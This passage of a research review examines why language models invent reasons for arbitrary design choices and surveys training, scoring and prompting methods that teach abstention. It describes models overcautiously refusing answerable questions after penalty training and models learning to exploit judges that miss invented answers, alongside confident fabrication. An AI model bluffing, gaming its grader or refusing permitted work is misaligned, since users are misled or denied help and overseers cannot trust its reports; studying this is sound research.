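Four models invented idioms more often than they accepted fake ones. The gap was largest for Qwen3, which rejected about four in five fakes but invented nearly every translation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 accepted fakes more often than they invented idioms.

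The first column is less reliable than it looks. Every idiom in the judging task was fake, so a model that rejected every Persian idiom would have got a perfect score. The wording of the question also had a large effect. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes under one version and 3.5% under the other. One version asked whether the idiom was real and the other whether it was fake, but the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on which version produced which result, so it is unclear whether the model tended to answer "yes" or "no".

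The other two columns measure knowledge as well as the tendency to invent. Qwen3 found a correct Persian equivalent for only 4.5% of the English idioms, and the instructions gave it no option to answer "I don't know". Hosseini and colleagues also counted word-for-word translations as inventions, although a model might offer one as a last resort and not as a claim that Persians say it.

### Do models judge better than they explain?

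The hypothesis does not hold as a general rule. Models judged poorly in tests involving suspicious coincidences, useless treatments and unfinished gazebos, and two of the six models in the Persian study were worse at judging than at producing. Of these results, only Kędra's directly concerns judging explanations that appeal to a purpose, and it covers two models from one company.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a model will often describe something whose existence it would deny if asked directly. Gemini 3.6 Flash did this with made-up terms, and Qwen3 may have done something similar with idioms. In the number-series experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, o3 rejected many of the patterns it had proposed, though it had more information when it judged them.

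Even this claim mixes up several differences. In these studies, the judging question was usually neutral and easy to answer with "no", while the producing question took something for granted and often offered no way out. Producing an answer may also require knowledge that judging one does not. A fairer test would ask the same model about the same random-choice items and vary one thing at a time. For the dark red benches in Ostley, whose minutes record the colour but no reason, the questions could be these:

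| | Takes no purpose for granted | Takes a purpose for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | "Someone wrote that the council chose dark red so that walkers could see the benches in fog. Do the minutes support this?" | "The council had a purpose in choosing dark red. Was it so that walkers could see the benches in fog?" |
| Producing | "What reason, if any, do the minutes give for the colour?" | "What was the council's purpose in choosing dark red?" |

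The model should judge purposes it invented in earlier conversations, so that they are as plausible as the ones it produces. The set also needs design choices with a documented purpose.

Suppose a model accepts 10% of the invented purposes in the top left question but supplies one 60% of the time in the question below it. The problem is then producing an explanation, and having the model check its own answers should help. If both figures are near 10% but rise to 60% in the right-hand column, the problem is the question's assumption that there is a purpose. The model would then need to check its answers with a neutral question, because one that assumed a purpose would lead it to approve the purpose it had invented.

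## Why models supply reasons they do not have

When a model invents a purpose for a bench's colour or a 37-second delay, the cause may be the text it learned from, how tests score its answers, people's preference for explanations, its training in step-by-step reasoning, or how it recognises names. Several of these causes can affect the same model, and fixing one may not fix another. Researchers have mostly studied them using other kinds of question, such as birthdays and incomplete maths problems, so applying their results to streets and club rules requires some extrapolation.

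### Writing about things that have a story

People tend to write about why a street bends when they know the reason. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 bends in a county have a known reason, and somebody has written about each of those. Writers mention only ten of the other 950, and say that nobody knows why those bends are there. Of these 60 passages, 83% contain a reason, although only 5% of the bends have a known reason. A model that learned to predict the next word from these passages would learn to follow "Why does the street bend?" with a reason.

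The support for this hypothesis is indirect. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that models absorb patterns of explanation from human writing, such as following "because" with a reason. It adds that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't count how often writers admit to not knowing a reason.

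Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes some of the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model may likewise explain a particular club's deadline with the reasons people usually give for deadlines.

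Gaps in the training text cause errors even if everything in the text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for models that have been through only the first stage of training, next-word prediction. They compare producing an answer with an easier task, sorting an even mix of valid statements and errors into the two kinds. Leaving out some small corrections, they show that

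error rate when producing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

A model that could not tell true statements from false ones would sort half of them wrongly, as a coin toss would, and so would produce almost nothing but errors. It cannot tell whether a birthday is correct if that birthday is missing from its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper by the same researchers, mentions notes of town meetings as another source of facts that appear only once. The reason for a bench's colour would be recorded in such notes.

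The proof concerns questions that have a true answer. If nobody recorded a reason, the model had no fact to learn, and the formula doesn't predict how often the model will invent a reason. But the proof still holds if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know", so it is evidence against blaming text selection alone.

To test for text selection, a researcher could compare a subject in which writers often admit ignorance with one in which they seldom do. Dictionaries often mark a word "origin unknown", for example, but guidebooks seldom say that the reason for a bend in a street is unknown. If text selection matters, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should admit ignorance more often about obscure words than about obscure streets. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, but give one copy thousands of additional true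 passages saying that a feature has no known reason. The researcher could then ask both copies about features those passages don't mention.

### Marking that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 600 correctly and abstains on the rest scores 600. If it instead guesses on the other 400, with a 10% chance of being right each time, it scores about 640 and gives about 360 false answers. Abstaining could score higher than guessing only if the test penalized wrong answers or gave some credit for abstaining.

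"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up material.

Their 2026 paper shows how this could discourage a developer from making a model more honest. The researchers gave four models 4,326 short factual questions and then added a simple check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent.

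| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty. The check removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers but lowered its accuracy by ten points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. More knowledge would not remove the problem entirely because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, some real questions can't be answered, however capable the model is.

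This argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped any particular model. It also assumes that every question has an answer to guess. If the council chose the colour of its benches by lot and the minutes give no reason, no purpose would be a correct answer to "Why are the benches dark red?" The right answer would be "The minutes give no reason", which ordinary right-or-wrong marking would reward. The incentive to invent purposes therefore comes from tests in which almost every question does have an answer, because a model learns from them that there is always something to guess.

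In Jung and Gonen's tests of made-up terms, Gemini 3.5 Flash invented meanings far more often than dates. If marking were the whole cause, a model should guess about everything. Lenient marking could still explain some of the difference, because a marker can check a date against a reference answer, but a plausible purpose or meaning is harder to reject. Kalai and colleagues note that language models mark several of the ten tests and may sometimes accept a bluff.

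A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions and give only one of them credit for abstaining. If models invent purposes because their answers are marked only right or wrong, the copy that gets no credit for abstaining should invent more purposes for random choices, even though neither copy saw questions about such choices in training.

### Readers who trust explanations

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which answers are better. If people prefer answers that include an explanation, a model will learn to provide one, whether or not it has a good one.

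In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations affect people's trust. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions while thinking aloud. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They prepared Theta's responses in advance so they could vary whether each one gave the right answer, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

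Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources were more helpful, because they increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. That is little protection against an invented purpose, which is often a single sentence too short to contradict itself, such as "The council chose dark red so that walkers could see the benches in fog."

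Kim and colleagues think models explain by default because people prefer longer answers, as models used as judges often do too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that a model will learn to produce detailed fabrications if the programs that score its answers during training reward length and confidence more than accuracy.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for this cause, because it measured whether people relied on answers, not which answers they would have chosen in training. The explanations in the experiment also supported a separate answer that was right or wrong, whereas an answer to "Why Thursday?" is itself an explanation. Someone who reads "no reason is recorded" may feel they have received no answer.

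A developer can test for this cause by running several hundred pairs of answers about random choices through the program that scores answers during training. In each pair, one answer invents a purpose and the other, of about the same length, says that no purpose is on record. If the program usually scores the invented purpose higher, training with it will encourage the model to invent purposes.

### Training to reason

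Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers often train them on problems in maths and programming, where a computer can check the result. One might expect writing out the working to help with questions that have no answer, since it gives the model more chances to detect what is missing.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *AbstentionBench*. Their test combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. Two of its categories are close to questions about design choices. In one, the questions have no documented, agreed answer, as with the direction of castle stairs. In the other, the questions come with a text that leaves out a necessary detail, as the club's minutes do. The researchers made some of these by deleting the background from maths and science problems and leaving only the final question.

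On questions they should have declined to answer, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse at this even in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most, and often made up the missing background. Letting one of them, s1.1, write more working made it more accurate on problems that had answers, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

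The working often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. If the same happens with design choices, a model might note in its working that the minutes give no reason for Thursday, then answer that the committee wanted a free weekend.

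Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each step of the second stage of training. These copies provide some evidence on several of the possible causes.

| Training step | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | Mostly better, but sharply worse when the text lacked a necessary detail |
| Learning from comparisons of better and worse answers | Mostly better |
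| Rewards for answers a computer can check | Worse |

The last row fits the argument about marking, since that step rewards a definite right answer. The middle row is evidence against preference as the main cause, at least in this model. The researchers suggest that the sharp drop in the first row may be because the examples included few questions with missing details. That would be a form of text selection in the second stage of training, since the model would have seen few examples of someone saying the record did not contain the answer.

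All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later results are more favourable to reasoning. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made models somewhat more accurate at judging whether claims were true or false. Reasoning training may therefore make a model better at rejecting false statements but worse at leaving a question open.

To test a particular model, someone can ask it about the same random choices with reasoning on and off, and compare its written reasoning with its final answers. If the model writes in its reasoning that no reason is recorded but gives one in its answer, it recognised the gap and failed to report it. If its reasoning never mentions the gap, the model failed earlier, by not recognising it. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, though. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported doing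 a calculation that they could find no trace of inside the model.

### Familiar names

Anthropic also studied Claude's internal workings to find out why it invents facts. The researchers found a group of internal connections, active by default, that leads the model to reply that it does not have enough information. When a question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a separate feature suppresses this default and the model answers. When the question was about "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not know, the default stayed active and the model declined to answer.

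The researchers then artificially activated the feature for known answers, and the model consistently claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess. The same fault can occur without interference if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognising the name suppresses the default, so the model produces a plausible answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), an earlier study of a small Google model, found much the same mechanism. Strengthening an internal signal for unfamiliar names made the model refuse nearly every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the signal for familiar names made it refuse slightly less often and, in one example, invent an answer.

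This mechanism predicts that models will invent more purposes for design choices in famous places than in obscure ones. A model has read a great deal about the English seaside resort of Brighton, but probably nothing about why a particular row of its benches is a particular colour. It may recognise the name and answer anyway. A question about the invented town of Ostley should leave the default active. If this prediction is right, tests that use only invented towns will underestimate how often a model invents purposes for the places people ask about.

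Results with little-known names support part of this prediction. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that models often refused to answer questions about little-known names and almost never refused for well-known ones. But some models never refused, and wrote a confident biography for every name. The default can also fail when a name is unfamiliar. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

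To test for this cause, researchers can give a model the same line of minutes several times, changing only the town's name from Ostley to a small real resort and then to Brighton. If the model invents more reasons for Brighton, that would suggest the name matters. Familiarity might not be the only explanation, because a model that knows more about Brighton also has more material for a story. With an open model, researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from that of extra knowledge by weakening the signal for familiar names without changing the question. The test should include choices with documented reasons as a control.

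### Why permission helps so much

In Ishikawa and colleagues' experiment, most models became far more likely to call a random number series random once an added sentence allowed that answer. The sentence couldn't give the models new facts or undo their training, so something about the question without it must have kept them from giving an answer they could already give.

Familiar names can't explain this, because the series contained none. Reasoning training isn't necessary either, since the added sentence also made a large difference to GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The other three causes all fit, because each could make a model usually give a pattern when asked for one, while leaving it able to respond differently. The added sentence makes "random" an answer that could be marked correct, and suggests that the reader will accept it. It also makes the prompt more like text in which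 the writer goes on to say that there is no pattern. The experiment can't show which of these matters most.

Permission doesn't always work, however. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A model could examine the number series because they were in the prompt, but the birthday question required it to judge whether it had learned the date.

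Another result suggests that this kind of misjudgement is common. In the 2026 paper, the researchers told four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. The models abstained more often than before, but they gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering. If they had guessed only because tests usually reward guessing, they should have stopped when the rules changed, so they also seem to have been too confident in their answers.

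Permission should therefore reduce invented purposes most when the prompt includes the minutes or the code, and less when the model answers from memory. It will also help some models more than others, as it did in Usman's test with a required form field.

If a model still invents reasons at a high rate despite the permissive sentence, even with the full record in the prompt, the tester can then change the town's name and read the model's written reasoning. If the rate stays high only when the model answers from memory, overconfidence is the more likely cause, and the tester can check this by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

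## Training models to say that no reason is known

A developer can train a model to say that a choice has no known reason, either by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding it for good answers. No published study appears to have done this for design choices. The evidence comes from tests on quiz questions, maths problems and questions with missing information, mostly with small open models.

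### Writing the target answers

The developer first writes target answers, the answers the model should learn to give. Each one states the reason status, describes what the records contain, and marks any guess as a guess. The set must include answers for all six statuses.

| Question, and what the model can see | Reason status | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the street bend? (1840 map, property deeds) | Unrecorded | "The bend is already on the 1840 map, and neither the map nor the deeds explain it. It may follow an older cart track, but that is a guess." |
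| Why are forms due on Thursday? (minutes with a reason) | Documented purpose | "So that the treasurer can bank the fees on Friday, according to the minutes." |
| Why does the program wait 37 seconds? (code, issue 88, code review) | Outside constraint and documented purpose | "The firewall refuses new connections for about 30 seconds after a drop. The programmer wanted a short wait, and 37 seconds was the shortest that always worked in a test." |
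| Why are Ostley's benches dark red? (minutes) | Unrecorded | "The minutes of 3 May 1988 record the colour but give no reason for it." |
| Why did early Unix listings skip names beginning with a dot? (nothing) | Documented purpose | "To leave out the entries '.' and '..'. People began hiding settings files this way later." |
| Why is the P-256 seed this string? (nothing) | Arbitrary pick | "It came from a random number generator started from the clock. Any other seed that gave a valid curve would have done." |
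| Why do new keyboards have the QWERTY layout? (nothing) | Inherited or copied | "Earlier keyboards had it." |
| Why did Sholes arrange the letters as he did? (nothing) | Disputed | "Historians disagree. Some trace the layout to telegraph equipment, and others think he wanted to stop the typebars colliding." |
| Why do most Norman castle stairs turn clockwise? (nothing) | Unrecorded | "Historians know of no medieval record that explains it. The earliest known version of the story about sword arms is from 1902." |

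A target must describe only searches of records that are in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the minutes, a target that includes a claim to have checked the agenda papers would teach the model to report searches it never made. Some prompts should include no records about an obscure choice, with an abstention as the target, such as "I don't know why your club chose Thursday, but the minutes may say."

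The targets should vary in wording, and only some should include a guess, or the model may learn a formula. Every topic should appear with several statuses, so the model can't learn, for example, that questions about streets never have an answer. Before writing any items, the developer should set aside a few whole kinds of choice, such as buildings and uniforms, for testing.

### Teaching by example

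An early way to teach a model to admit ignorance was to sort questions by what it already knew. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set.
2. Separate the questions it answers correctly from the rest.
3. Add "I am sure" to the correct answer for questions the model got right, and "I am unsure" to the correct answer for those it got wrong.
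4. Train the model on the results.

Three trained models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions in three collections of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented concepts. With ordinary training, the same models declined at most 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse.

These collections contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. A later comparison suggests that training can push a model towards doing this. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained a model with a version of R-Tuning that used "I don't know" as the target for any general-knowledge question the model had failed 256 times. When they then gave it school maths problems, it declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, compared with 83% before this training.

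R-Tuning also teaches a model about its own knowledge, and "I am unsure" doesn't distinguish a reason the model never learned from a reason nobody recorded. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, trained models to explain why a question has no definite answer. One of their examples asks which animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, a question with no answer because the object on top is a fruit.

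The researchers began with 20 handwritten pairs of questions, each containing an answerable question and a similar unanswerable one. Using these as examples, the model rewrote 5,568 answerable questions as unanswerable ones. It then wrote a reply to each, after being told what was wrong with the question. Next, it scored how much each new question and reply differed from the original pair, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. They trained the model on the rest and repeated the process, stopping after three rounds.

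One model, Vicuna, improved at detecting unanswerable questions, from 0.55 to 0.68 on one test and from 0.72 to 0.79 on another, where 1 is perfect. Its scores for identifying what was wrong with the questions rose from 0.08 to 0.44 and from 0.13 to 0.45, which is still low, especially with only four types of problem to choose from. Similarly, a model may learn to notice that a purpose is missing well before it can reliably identify which of six statuses applies.

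Deng and colleagues scored differences because the model was poor at classifying questions as answerable or unanswerable. For design choices, a developer can avoid that problem by pairing minutes that give a reason with a copy that does not. The developer deletes the reason from the copy and checks that it does not appear elsewhere in the text.

### Making a helpful instruction permanent

Many models behave better when the prompt says they may abstain. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained that improvement into a model using a single question. The question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the rate for the first sixteen minutes.

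Li and Gu made a copy of the model and told the copy to answer if the given information was enough to answer the question, and to abstain otherwise. The original model, without that instruction, wrote 32 answers to the payphone question. At each word of these answers, the training compared the two models' probabilities for the next word and adjusted the original to be more like the copy. Li and Gu repeated this ten times. They never told either model whether the question had an answer.

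The test had 744 questions on mathematics, history and science. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model:

| Version | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Original, with the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
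| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the same question with the missing rate restored did not help, so the benefit depended on the information being missing. Five short training questions with missing information but no maths also helped, though less on average.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of question. Li and Gu tried six other unanswerable questions, and overall accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 83.9%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone question and 66.9% for the original model. On a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the method did slightly worse than the instruction alone.

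Li and Gu conclude that answerable questions dilute the training. But training on the mixed set also led to fewer wrongful abstentions (0.9% compared with 3.2%). Most design choices have reasons, so this reduction may be worth some loss elsewhere.

This kind of training is also limited because the model learns from a copy of itself. If the copy still invents a purpose for the benches after being told that it may abstain, the trained model will learn to invent one too.

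### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Marking answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing, so researchers have tried rewards that score "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer.

*TruthRL* gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method compares answers to the same question, so these rewards favour "I don't know" over a wrong answer.

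Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on one set of factual questions and tested it on four. With retrieved documents in the prompt, its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% on average, and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. It abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method answered correctly. It also kept its ability in school maths and declined only 2.7% of the problems, while the R-Tuning version had declined most of them.

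Another approach, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the credit for being right:

reward = o − (q − o)²

Here o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. The researchers prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state the true probability that it is right.

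Their training questions resembled matched pairs of minutes. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. On these questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy. On six other kinds of test, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR, which is still large.

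RLCR alone would not stop a model from inventing purposes. A model that answered "So that walkers can see them in fog (3% confident)" would lose less than a thousandth of a point, and a reader might remember the explanation without remembering how low the confidence was.

### Charging for wrong answers

A larger penalty for errors makes a model abstain unless it is more confident. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is

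p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model that maximises its score will answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

| Threshold t | Charge for an error | Value of an answer with an 80% chance | Value of a guess with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −2.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −8.0 |

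At a threshold of t = 0.75, for example, the guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, while abstaining scores 0. (Kalai and colleagues' paper lists the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The reward in *TruthRL* corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

RLCR is closely related to this rule. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, without changing when the model should answer. Suppose a model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q. Its rewards over those thresholds add up to q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives the RLCR rewards, 1 − (1 − q)² and −q². *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly derives its reward by averaging over thresholds. A model trained this way can report a confidence, and the user can choose the threshold later.

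Training one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. The training method divided the rewards for each group of answers by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers and four abstentions. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9, but after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, each wrong answer scores −1 and each abstention scores 1 in both cases, so the model doesn't learn to be more cautious at the higher threshold.

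He and colleagues removed the division and gradually shrank the largest penalties during training. When the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% requested. It did worst on obscure facts, and on one test of these its accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points. The reason for a club's deadline is also an obscure fact, so a threshold is a weak safeguard when the model answers from memory.

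### Full credit for the right status

For Ostley's benches, "The minutes give no reason" is a correct answer, not an abstention, so it should earn the full point. If it were scored as an abstention, the best possible score on every such item would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from reading the record correctly. "I don't know" should earn 0, because the model could have read the minutes.

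With a threshold of 0.75 and the minutes in the prompt, the rewards would be:

| Answer | Minutes give a reason | Minutes give no reason |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose in the minutes | 1 | Not possible |
| Any other purpose, stated as fact or with "probably" | −3 | −3 |
| "The minutes give no reason" | −3 | 1 |
| "The minutes give no reason. Perhaps it was for visibility, but that is a guess." | −3 | 1 |
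| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The model should earn this credit only when it can see the evidence, or for well-known cases such as castle stairs.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) already counts a correct abstention as a correct answer. About 60% of its training questions were unanswerable. With the penalty of 3, a model that always said "The minutes give no reason" would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on such a mix. If 80% of the items lacked a reason, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Always giving this answer yields a positive average score whenever the share of items without a reason is greater than the threshold t, so that share should stay well below t.

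Rewarding abstentions may work better here than it did in *TruthRL*. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for any abstention, whether or not abstaining was correct, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%. Giving a full point for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in advance did not help on average. They suggest that those labels went out of date as training changed what the model knew. The same problem should not arise here, because whether a set of minutes contains a reason does not change during training.

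The reward program has to distinguish a statement that no reason is known from an ordinary abstention. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a judge model that separates "unanswerable" from "abstain", and a developer could adapt that division. People should check samples of the judge's marks throughout training, because the model being trained will learn to produce any kind of invented purpose that the judge misses.

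### When a model stops answering

Penalizing wrong answers can make a model abstain even on questions it can answer correctly. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to begin each response by choosing whether to answer or refuse, and penalized wrong answers. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

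The harder questions in the training set caused this. The model lost points for answering them, and its growing tendency to decline spread to questions it could answer. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions, the probability of declining stayed at 100%. Once a model almost never answers, training has little effect on whether it answers, so the model can remain stuck. A larger model recovered, but only after about 6,000 further steps. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, which the developer may mistake for progress.

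A training set of design choices could easily teach a model to answer "I don't know" every time. If a correct purpose scores 1, an invented one scores −3, and 60% of items have no documented purpose, a model that states a purpose for every item averages at best 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. Always saying "I don't know" would raise that to 0. Full credit for naming the right status, such as "no reason is known", would reward a more informative answer, but the model can learn this only if it sometimes names the status before it settles into always saying "I don't know". Training it on example answers first would make that more likely.

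Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by making the model always answer and report its confidence during training, and applying the threshold only when people use it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep abstention as an option but change what the training maximises:

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm of the probability of a right answer falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the model can't improve its score by giving up on right answers altogether. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In an earlier maze experiment, ordinary rewards had often taught a program either never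 to take the safe option or always to take it.

### Testing on unfamiliar choices

A model may learn to handle only meeting minutes and code. The final test should therefore use kinds of choice that the developer kept out of training, with new wordings and new formats for the records.

Caution carries over to new subjects in some studies but not in others. Li and Gu's payphone training improved answers about history, and *TruthRL* did well on three question sets it had not trained on. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that confidence scores adjusted on one set of questions led to a net loss on another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes earlier findings that abstention learned from examples transfers poorly and that later training can erode it. Developers should repeat the test each time they train the model further for another purpose.

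The most obvious failure is a model that answers every "why" question with a stock phrase, such as "No reason is recorded" when the user asks why ice floats. To catch this, the test should include questions about mechanisms and about design choices whose reason is in the prompt. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports both the share of unanswerable questions a model refused and the share of its refusals that were correct. A model that repeats a stock phrase scores well on the first measure and badly on the second.

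A trained model can also fail by still inventing purposes but putting "perhaps" in front of them. Even without special training, models' hedges are a poor guide to errors. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. When a question left unclear who or what it was about, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or noted the missing context. If training rewards hedging, a model can learn to hedge everything. The tester should check whether the model says "perhaps" much more often when the record gives no reason, and whether it also says that evidence is missing.

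A model can also start refusing because of a question's topic or format. If the training set never records a reason for a street's bend, the word "street" may be enough to trigger "no reason is recorded". *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models choosing an "Unknown" option for questions they could answer, and attributes this mainly to training on example answers. A tester can check for a topic effect by adding the same reason, such as "so that carts could turn", to records about a street, a farmyard and a warehouse. The model should report the reason in all three cases.

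### Prompting, records or training

Training is one of three ways to reduce invented purposes, and they fix different problems.

| Method | Cost | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence allowing "no reason is recorded" | A few extra words in each prompt | A model that can see the record is silent but gives a purpose anyway | Missing records, or users who leave the sentence out |
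| Records to search | Collecting the records, and longer prompts | A model that has no way of knowing the reason | A model that reads a silent record and still invents a purpose |
| Training | Access to the model's internal numbers, training items, computing time and repeated testing | A habit of inventing purposes, whatever the wording of the prompt | Missing records |

The experiments with *TruthRL* show how records and training work together. These are average results for Llama 3.1 8B on the four sets of questions:

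| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Retrieved documents only | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Training only | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Both | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Giving this model documents without training increased its right answers but did not reduce its wrong ones. Training it without documents replaced many wrong answers with abstentions but could not supply facts it lacked. In another model, however, documents alone reduced wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%.

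Prompting is less predictable than training. Li and Gu's instruction improved results on unanswerable questions by about 70% as much as their training did. But when Damani and colleagues asked a model with ordinary training to analyse its own uncertainty, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with their reward had a gap of 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

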